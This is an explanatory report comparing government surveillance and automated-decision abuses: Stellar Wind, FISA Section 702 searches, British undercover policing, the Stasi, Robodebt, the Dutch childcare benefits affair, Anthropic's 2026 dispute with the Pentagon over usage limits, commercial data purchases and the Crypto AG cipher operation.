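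Five inspectors general, the officials who audit their own agencies, investigated the programme together and published a summary, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). They found that one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, largely created the programme's legal basis for its first year and a half. Yoo argued that the Constitution gives the president authority over intelligence in wartime and that Congress could not take this away by passing a law such as FISA. He did not discuss the Supreme Court's leading case on the limits of presidential power, in which the justices stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Yoo's supervisor did not know about the programme, so nobody checked his reasoning. The Justice Department's inspector general called this arrangement "extraordinary and inappropriate".

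Yoo's successors did check it, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the President’s Surveillance Program* (2009) covers the dispute that followed. By March 2004 the department's new lawyers had concluded that they could find no legal basis for the programme's bulk collection of internet records. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve a renewal. On 10 March two of Bush's senior aides went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft for a signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme the next day without the department's approval, and Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several colleagues prepared to resign. Bush then backed down and suspended the collection of internet records.

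This is one of the clearest examples of officials restraining a domestic controller from the inside, though a rather limited one. Bulk collection of internet records stopped for only about four months, until the surveillance court approved it under a different law in July 2004. The wiretapping continued throughout, and the public knew about none of it.

The *New York Times* revealed the wiretapping on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year at the White House's request. Congress responded mainly by changing the law to allow what the NSA had been doing. A temporary law in 2007 and a longer-lasting one in 2008 let the agency collect foreigners' messages inside the United States without a court order for each target. The 2008 law protected phone companies from lawsuits over their help with Stellar Wind, but it also ordered the inspectors general to investigate the programme,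 and without that requirement the public might know far less about it.

The inspectors general found little sign that the NSA's surveillance programme had made Americans safer, though senior intelligence officials told them it had filled a gap. Their longer report (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009) describes an FBI review of a sample of the tips the FBI had received from the programme between 2001 and 2004. Only 1.2 per cent had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist. A later review of leads from the wiretapping between August 2004 and January 2006 found no significant contributions. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA* attributes this partly to secrecy, which kept the information from people who could have used it. The government withheld the longer report until the *New York Times* sued for it, and released redacted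 versions in 2015 and 2016.

Nobody lost a job or was prosecuted for running Stellar Wind, the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. FBI agents searched the home of Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had told the New York Times about the program, but prosecutors never charged him. Two lawyers for an Islamic charity, whom the government had wiretapped, won about $20,000 each in 2010, but an appeals court overturned the award.

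### How a law about foreigners reaches Americans

The 2008 law contained Section 702, which allows the government to target foreigners abroad, who have much less protection under American law than Americans do. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court a list of the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules they will follow. If the court approves, the NSA can choose its own targets for up to a year and order American companies to hand over the targets' messages. The NSA had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

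When the NSA targets people abroad, it can also collect Americans' messages to them. Suppose a student in Ohio emails a cousin in Karachi whom the NSA is targeting. The agency is not allowed to target the student, but it collects her emails to the cousin, which the government calls "incidental" collection. If the FBI receives the cousin's messages, an agent can later search them for the student's name and read her emails without a warrant.

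The FBI receives only the messages of foreigners who are relevant to its own national security investigations. In 2025 these made up about 3 per cent of all targets, or some 10,600. The agent must also have a specific reason to expect the search to find foreign intelligence. Privacy advocates call these "backdoor searches" because an agent who wanted to tap the student's phone directly would have to go to a judge first.

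The government publishes a yearly count of the search terms the FBI used to look for Americans. The 2022 figure comes from a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the others come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| Year to November | FBI search terms for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The government reported up to 3.4 million FBI searches for 2021, but it counted repeats that year, and more than half came from one investigation of foreign hackers. The newer figures still don't show how many people the FBI searched for. One person can account for ten search terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If an agent runs 50 terms together and one of them belongs to an American, the government counts all 50.

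Many of the older searches broke the rules. According to the Wikipedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, the FBI ran more than 70,000 searches in March 2017 for security reviews of people who needed access to its buildings. A surveillance court opinion released in May 2023 found that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times, including to look up crime victims, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023).

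Some of these searches were about politics. The Record reported that in June 2020 the FBI ran searches on 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. An analyst also ran 13 searches on people suspected of involvement in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, according to PBS's *Court says FBI broke rules when scouring foreign intelligence*. Another analyst ran a single batch search on 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. The court described a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries", as quoted in the privacy group EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023).

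The FBI blamed a misunderstanding between its staff and Justice Department lawyers about the rules. That is believable for most of the 278,000 searches, because so many look like routine checks with no political purpose. Nothing in the court's findings suggests that anyone used the results to blackmail or smear people, as the FBI had tried to do to King. The people affected included both racial justice protesters and supporters of President Trump, which also makes a partisan campaign less likely. Still, a protester is wronged when an agent can read her private messages for no good reason, and she would probably never find out.

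### The reforms and the missing count

The FBI began tightening its rules on searches for Americans in 2021, and Congress tightened them further in April 2024. Agents now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American, and they must write down a reason. They may no longer search solely for evidence of an ordinary crime, with a few exceptions such as threats to life. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American. Backers of the 2024 law say it made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop.

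The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) is the most detailed favourable assessment. Staff at the board, a federal watchdog, found that 98.5 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules. If that rate held in 2025, about 110 searches that year broke them. The staff also judged that the programme had helped to stop terrorists and hackers, and that its limits would make it "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", as the board had first concluded in 2014. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) discussed the staff's concern that the reforms may have made agents reluctant to run searches they should run.

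There are reasons to be less confident. The FBI's searches for politicians, journalists, religious leaders and similar people or groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, though a rise in searches doesn't prove misuse. The report also comes only from staff. The board had no quorum to vote on it because President Trump had removed three members in January 2025, leaving one.

The bigger doubt is that the FBI didn't count some searches. Its software had a filter that let agents narrow a set of results to particular people without recording this as a new search. According to the Brennan Center, a law institute that wants a warrant requirement, nobody audited these searches, so "we simply do not know" how many were abusive. The Justice Department shut the filter down in 2024. In March 2026, however, the surveillance court reportedly found that the FBI had been using a similar tool, and that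 the NSA and CIA had tools like it. That opinion was still secret months later. The drop in the official count is too large to dismiss, but nobody outside the government can say how much of it reflects fewer searches.

Americans have had little success in challenging the searches in court. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't prove that the government had secretly collected their messages. Criminal defendants have a better chance, since prosecutors must tell them if evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) covers the case of one such defendant, Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident who had pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism. More than thirteen years after his arrest, a federal judge ruled that the FBI should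 have had a warrant for its searches, but let the evidence stand because the agents had acted in good faith.

### The 2026 renewal

Congress renewed Section 702 for only two years in 2024, so it had to vote again in April 2026. It first passed short extensions. The House then approved a three-year renewal, which stalled in the Senate on 5 June when seven Republicans joined Democrats in a procedural vote, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension. Nineteen Republicans and all but seven Democrats voted against it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

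Privacy was only part of the reason for the lapse. A group of Republicans wanted a warrant requirement, but many Democrats objected mainly to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist from the housing agency, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Democratic leaders said they could support renewal once the Senate had confirmed a permanent director. Trump then refused to sign any renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill. The lapse shows that rival politicians can block a power they don't trust each other to hold, but it is weaker evidence that Congress will protect people's messages when the parties get along.

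The lapse also changed little in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued before the law expired remain in force until their own end date, in this case 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. Glenn Gerstell, a former top lawyer at the NSA, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid.

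In November voters gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Some senior members of Congress then tried to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met. One of them, Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). A Republican senator proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The law was still expired on 20 November.

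### Britain and East Germany

In 1968 London's Metropolitan Police set up the Special Demonstration Squad, whose officers lived undercover among political activists for years at a time. Many used the names of dead children. Some had long sexual relationships with women who did not know they were police officers, and at least one had a child with an activist. The squad and a later sister unit spied on more than 1,000 groups, most of them on the left, and on people close to the family of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whose racist killers the police had failed to bring to justice.

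A BBC documentary described the squad in 2002, but the worst of its conduct stayed hidden until 2010, when a woman found her boyfriend's passport in a name she didn't recognise. He was Mark Kennedy, an undercover officer in the squad's sister unit. Activists exposed him, journalists identified other undercover officers, and in 2014 the home secretary announced a public inquiry. Its first report, in 2023, concluded that the police could not justify the squad's methods and that ministers would have closed it quickly if the public had known about them. The inquiry was still hearing evidence more than ten years after it was announced. No officer has faced trial over the undercover relationships. The police have apologised and paid compensation to several of the women, and a tribunal awarded one of them, Kate Wilson, £229,471 in 2022.

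East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, used methods very like COINTELPRO's. In January 1976, three months before the Church Committee published its final reports, the Stasi issued a directive on *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"). Under it, officers were to ruin dissidents' reputations, arrange failures in their careers and spread suspicion within their groups, using means such as anonymous letters and false rumours.

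East Germans knew about the Stasi and feared it, but they had no way to investigate it. The country had no independent newspaper to print stolen files, no opposition in parliament to demand an inquiry, and no court that would hear a dissident's claim. Some victims blamed themselves or their friends for misfortunes the Stasi had arranged. Crowds began occupying its offices in December 1989, when the regime was already collapsing and officers were burning and shredding records. Germany has let people read their own files since 1992, and since 2019 it has offered victims of *Zersetzung* a one-time payment of €1,500. Russia never opened the KGB's archives in the same way, so much less is known about what it did to individual Soviet citizens.

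### Exposure and remedy compared

| Case | Years until exposure | Who exposed it | What stopped | Punishment and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | 15 (1956–1971) | Burglars, then reporters and the Senate | The FBI closed all its programmes | No convictions for COINTELPRO itself; $264,000 for one party and $1.85 million over the Hampton raid |
| Stellar Wind | 4 (2001–2005) | Officials who talked to the *New York Times* | Bulk internet records, for about four months; Congress and the courts later authorised most of the programme | No punishment; an appeals court overturned the only award |
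| Improper Section 702 searches | About 3 for the 2020 protesters (2020–2023) | The surveillance court, in an opinion the government released | Most searches for evidence of ordinary crimes; official search counts fell sharply | The FBI said it had held staff to account; no known compensation |
| British undercover police | 42 (1968–2010) | Activists, then journalists and a public inquiry | The police disbanded both units | No trials over the relationships; payments to several women |
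| Stasi | About 40 (1950–1989), or 14 for the 1976 directive | Crowds, as the regime fell | The whole ministry | Few convictions; €1,500 for victims of *Zersetzung* |

The democracies' secrets stayed hidden about as long as the dictatorship's. British police kept theirs for about as long as the Stasi did, and the *Zersetzung* directive came out slightly faster than COINTELPRO. But exposing COINTELPRO took eight burglars and a free press, while exposing the Stasi's secrets took the fall of the East German state.

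Sceptics of domestic control can point out that people with the power to intervene often knew at least part of what was happening. Robert Kennedy approved the wiretaps on Martin Luther King. Successive chief judges of the surveillance court and a few leaders in Congress knew about the Stellar Wind surveillance programme but could not discuss it with most of their colleagues. The first disclosures came from people who broke the law or their oaths of secrecy, and the government pursued them harder than it pursued the officials responsible. The FBI assigned about 200 agents to find the burglars who took files from its office in Media, Pennsylvania, but never caught them.

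But domestic institutions did a great deal once someone alerted them. Senators forced the FBI to open its files, which Americans could hardly have done to a foreign intelligence service. The reforms also built on one another. The inquiries of the 1970s led to the creation of the surveillance court that later found the improper searches. The public could read the court's opinion partly because of a 2015 law requiring the government to review the court's important rulings for release. Congress passed that law after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's programmes in 2013.

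In the American cases, the time between the start of an abuse and its public exposure fell from fifteen years to four to about three. This is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because the recent abuses we know about are necessarily the ones that came out quickly. An abuse that began in 2020 and takes fifteen years to come out won't be public until 2035.

Between 2022 and 2025, the official number of FBI searches for Americans fell by 94 per cent. The same agency ran the searches throughout, so its nationality can't explain the fall. The likelier causes are requirements for written reasons, advance approval and audits of every search, along with agents' fear of punishment for mistakes. This suggests that citizens should look for such checks in a controller. Some searches went uncounted, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but they too suggest that checks matter, since they took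 place where recording and auditing stopped.

Exposing abuses quickly matters more as surveillance requires fewer people. Under COINTELPRO, agents had to think up each action and write each letter, and the FBI approved an average of about three actions a week. By contrast, one analyst with a database searched for 19,000 political donors in a single batch. An AI system that could also read the donors' messages would let far fewer officials do much more harm before anyone found out.

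A president can also dismiss some of the watchdogs. In January 2025, Trump removed the three members of the privacy board and dismissed about 17 inspectors general. One was the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office had helped write the report on Stellar Wind.

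## Automated decisions and AI in the hands of one's own government

People know at once when they get a letter demanding money but may never find out that their government is spying on them, so we might expect a government to correct a faulty benefits system much faster than a secret wiretap. Australia and the Netherlands both ran systems that wrongly demanded money from residents on a huge scale. In each case, control was entirely domestic, since a national agency owned and ran the system and answered to national courts.

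### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used a scheme now known as Robodebt to find people it had overpaid. The scheme used data matching and division, not machine learning. Unemployment pay and similar benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. Centrelink compared the fortnightly earnings that claimants had reported to it with the totals that employers had reported to the tax office. When these didn't match, Centrelink told the claimant to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If the claimant didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period of employment on the tax record, which was often the whole year.

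Averaging works for someone on a steady salary but fails for people with irregular earnings, who are the most likely to claim benefits. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims A$530 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits, so she owes nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averaging spreads evenly as A$1,000 a fortnight. Under the rules in 2016, a single claimant lost 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 a fortnight, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. On an income of A$1,000, she would lose A$522.60 of her A$530. Over 13 fortnights, this would add up to a false debt of A$6,793.80.

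Centrelink told Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman, that she owed A$2,754, and took her tax refund. After she sued, it checked her actual earnings and found that it had overpaid her by A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in her case that income averaging alone could not prove a debt.

Before Robodebt, staff looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its peak, the system sent out roughly that many letters a week. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful demands at A$1.76 billion or more, made against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million.

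A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law, but nobody told the cabinet about that advice when it approved the plan. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. Robodebt lost money, costing about A$971 million to run and recovering about A$406 million that the government could keep.

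Claimants could appeal throughout. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging was unlawful and cancelled the debts in those cases. The government didn't challenge these rulings in a higher court, where the judgment would have been public, and didn't apply them to anyone else. The right to appeal therefore protected citizens much less than it might seem to, because a successful appeal corrected one person's debt and left the formula running.

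The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation under the 2021 settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the commission uncovered evidence about what officials knew. In 2024 the head of the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an allowance towards childcare costs in advance, based on what they expect to spend. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give each application a risk score, an estimate of how likely it was to contain mistakes. Staff then checked by hand the applications with the highest scores. The model used details such as income and family size, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff could see the score but not the reasons for it.

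The tax authority has never published the model's full weights, but invented numbers can show what a nationality factor does. Suppose 900 citizens and 100 non-citizens apply, and 4 per cent of each group make a mistake. Staff have time to check 100 applications. Because the model adds points for being foreign, it selects 50 non-citizens and 50 citizens. Staff find two mistakes in each group, which is half of the non-citizens' mistakes but only one in eighteen of the citizens'. If someone then divides each group's confirmed mistakes by its total applications, non-citizens seem nine times as likely to make a mistake, although both groups make them at the same rate. A model that learned from those figures would become more biased.

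A high score led only to a check, but the check could ruin a parent financially because the tax authority often reclaimed a whole year's allowance over a small error. For example, a mother might have childcare costs of €12,000, receive an allowance of €10,000, and fall €200 short on her own €2,000 share. A proportionate correction would be about €167, but the tax authority would demand the full €10,000, sixty times as much. If it also judged her grossly negligent, it would refuse her a payment plan.

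Investigators harmed many of the families without using the model. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they stopped the allowance of every parent who used it and then asked each parent to prove their innocence. The model therefore accounts for part of the discrimination, but harsh law and human suspicion caused much of the damage.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed parliament and the judges as well as the tax authority. The country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing demands for years and reversed its position only in October 2019. The Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. In 2022, it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million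 for a separate blacklist of about 270,000 people.

By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, or more if they can show larger losses, and to the cancellation of many debts, but some have waited years for a decision. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Two months later Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in the general election, and he led the next government.

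The tax authority also used nationality as a proxy, in its case for whether a parent's paperwork was likely to be wrong. This disproportionately harmed residents with foreign roots. Those who were not citizens could not vote in national elections, so domestic control protected them less than it protected other residents.

The victims in both countries had the letters, so the truth could come out without a burglary or a leak of state secrets. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament still needed years to get anyone to act.

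### The demand for "any lawful use"

Software makers rarely have much say in how a government uses their products. In 2026, the American AI company Anthropic tried to keep some say, and the Defense Department punished it for doing so.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The military's terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The defence department saw no danger in the arrangement at the time. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded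 the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what the country needs, and take Claude without the limits.

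Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label about an hour later and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including non-military business. Congress had created the power to label suppliers in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign spies, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

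Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater".

The government didn't act as if it had found a saboteur. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a same-day *Washington Post* report that the military was using Claude in its war against Iran.

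### Two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the president's order and one of the labels while the case continued. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other label. Its judges thought that one company's financial losses mattered less than the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

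In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The whole case for the label rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael warned in it that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. By the summer the government had dropped this argument, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. MeriTalk reported that the department had already completed about two-thirds of the switch by June.

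A week after the ruling, Michael insisted that the company was still blacklisted, though *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described some disagreement within the administration. Michael had a point, since the second label was still in force. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that label by two votes to one.

The judges in Washington reached the opposite result from Lin under a different statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes them as having "no quarrel" with her reading of the older statute. The one they applied, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. The majority held that this includes a well-meaning company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks. They disagreed with Lin more directly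 about motive, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

| | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law, from 2010 | Federal supply-chain law, from 2018 |
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Court | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
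| Early ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, 2–1 |

Lin's ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit decided its case, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear that case, and the court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under only one of the two laws.

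### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's main argument was democratic. Americans elect a president to command the armed forces and a Congress to decide what those forces may do, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can forbid a lawful use because it disapproves, its private managers are making public policy. People who worry about surveillance may like Anthropic's limits, but another company could forbid tax inspectors to use its model to investigate corporate tax avoidance, and voters couldn't remove its managers either.

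There was also a practical argument. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December that the military would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception, and no commander wants to do that in a crisis. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Government lawyers added that the military cannot inspect models as it would hardware, because they are too large and opaque. That is true, but it applies equally to Claude's competitors, as the government conceded.

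Anthropic agreed that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended.

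The two sides differ most over how much the word "lawful" protects people. The benefits cases give some reason to doubt that it protects them much. Australian officials treated averaging as lawful for more than four years, and Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing demands for even longer. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government first decides what is lawful, and courts may correct it years later if somebody can show harm, which few people can do when surveillance is secret. Still, a restriction in a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for a law, because the supplier can drop it, the public can't enforce it, and the government can buy from a competitor.

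### Buying data about citizens

Much of what a government would need for mass surveillance is for sale. Many phone apps record the phone's location, and advertising companies pass it on to data brokers, who sell it along with records of purchases, addresses and web browsing. The location records usually carry a code number instead of a name, but anyone with a property register and a staff list can identify the owner of a phone that is at the same house every night and the same office every weekday.

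In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it didn't think the ruling applied to location data it bought. Agencies can buy data from a broker without any court's approval, while even surveillance under Section 702 requires a court to approve the rules each year. Advisers to the director of national intelligence warned, in a report that the government declassified in 2023, that such commercial data now covers nearly everyone and is as sensitive as what spies could once get only by targeting a person. The House passed a bill in 2024 to require a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. The intelligence agencies adopted their own rules on commercial data that year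 and can change them.

So far, most people have been protected mainly by the time it takes to read their data. As an invented example, suppose an analyst needs two hours to turn one person's locations, purchases and public posts into a profile of their politics, religion, health and friends. Profiling the 100,000 people who attended a march would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 analysts. An agency would need a very good reason to commit that much labour. If an AI system could write each profile for 20 cents, the whole job would cost $20,000 and might take a weekend, and the agency would need no new data or legal power. If the system wrongly described 1 per cent of the marchers as dangerous, 1,000 people would be under suspicion for no reason, and unlike Amato, they wouldn't receive a letter.

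Agencies have good reasons to want these methods, which can also find spies and traffickers. The lawsuits concerned how the government punished Anthropic, so neither court had to decide whether the department meant to profile Americans. The limit mattered even without proof of that intent, because the clause would also have governed later officials.

### Three American answers

Every party to the dispute was American, but they disagreed about what protection Americans were owed. The department offered citizens the protection existing law gave them, while the company thought they needed more because the law was out of date. Lin ruled that the government couldn't punish the company for saying so, and two judges in Washington ruled that the military could exclude it for refusing the contract. No court decided whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought about people it doesn't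 suspect of anything.

Knowing that the military's AI was under domestic control would not have helped an American predict how it would treat her. She would have needed to know what the contract ruled out, what the law allowed the government to buy, and who could check. When the Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI and Google, the terms that protected her may have changed even though the controller was still domestic.

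Domestic institutions deserve credit for letting her find out about this. Anthropic sued the military in wartime, won in one court, and put the government's emails on the public record. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company suing the People's Liberation Army, let alone its competitors' employees supporting the lawsuit.

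That openness depends on companies being willing to refuse. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic made much the same argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A supplier that has seen this may well sign without complaint, and then the public would have no dispute to read about.

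## Case reports of harm and protection under foreign control

Governments have harmed their own people, including Australian welfare claimants, Dutch parents and American protesters, but foreign controllers do harm too. They can spy on people, cut off services people depend on, manipulate what people read, or coerce them into changing their behaviour. A case of foreign harm supports the assumption that domestic control is a good sign only if a domestic controller would have been less likely to do the same, which is true of several well-documented cases.

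### Crypto AG

For much of the twentieth century, many governments protected their secret messages with cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. It sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American dictatorships and the Vatican. Its customers did not know that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had bought the company in 1970. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the operation in February 2020 after obtaining the CIA's internal history of it. The Daily Herald also ran the *Post*'s account, under the title *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

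A machine of this kind produces a stream of random-looking characters and adds them to the message one by one. The recipient's machine produces the same stream and subtracts it. An eavesdropper who can't predict the stream learns almost nothing. In the 1960s Peter Jenks, an analyst at the NSA, realized that an electronic circuit could produce a stream that looked random and endless but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern.

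Repeating the stream can expose messages because an eavesdropper can cancel it out. Suppose the letters are numbered from A (0) to Z (25), and the count then returns to 0. If the next character in the stream is 10, the machine adds it to T (19) and gets D (3). If the same 10 is used again, it turns M (12) into W (22). An eavesdropper who subtracts 22 from 3, counting round the alphabet, gets 7, which is also the difference between T and M. Anyone who can then guess part of one message, such as an ambassador's title, can read the matching part of the other. Crypto's real designs were much subtler.

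The NSA designed all the internal workings of Crypto's first all-electronic model, which went on sale in 1967. The company made secure versions of its products for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. Rigging sometimes cut the time needed to break a message from months to seconds. Two of Crypto's own engineers, who didn't know about the rigging, found they could crack one machine by comparing just 100 characters of coded text with the original. The company fired another engineer in 1977 after he apparently fixed the machines in Syria and the NSA found it could no longer read Syrian messages.

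The Germans left in the early 1990s because they feared exposure. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994, and the agency kept the company until 2018. At times, including in the 1980s, about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines. The Americans could read 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's traffic, and they gave Britain intelligence about Argentina during the Falklands War. They also targeted Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, all NATO allies, which dismayed their German partners.

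This is strong evidence for the assumption. The Soviet Union and China distrusted Crypto and never bought from it, so they avoided the rigged machines it sold to over a hundred other countries. The CIA's ownership also stayed hidden for 50 years, longer than COINTELPRO or the British undercover squad, and no customer's parliament could order the CIA to open its files. The *Baltimore Sun* had, however, printed parts of the story in 1995.

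*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) gives a Swiss parliamentary committee's findings in English. Swiss intelligence learned in 1993 who owned the company, kept this from its ministers, and used what it knew to read other countries' messages, later with American consent. According to SecurityWeek, the parliament concluded that the government "carries some of the responsibility". In its original German report, the committee (GPDel, 2020) also criticised the intelligence service for playing down the affair's relevance to its present work.

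The committee believed that Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect its designs, and it advised the government not to buy encryption from abroad. But another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weak devices to Swiss federal agencies and the bank UBS, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF. The defence ministry discovered the problem between 2002 and 2008 and fixed it. Buying from a Swiss firm hadn't protected those agencies. It helped that Swiss officials could take the machines apart, which the committee thought was possible only with a domestic manufacturer.

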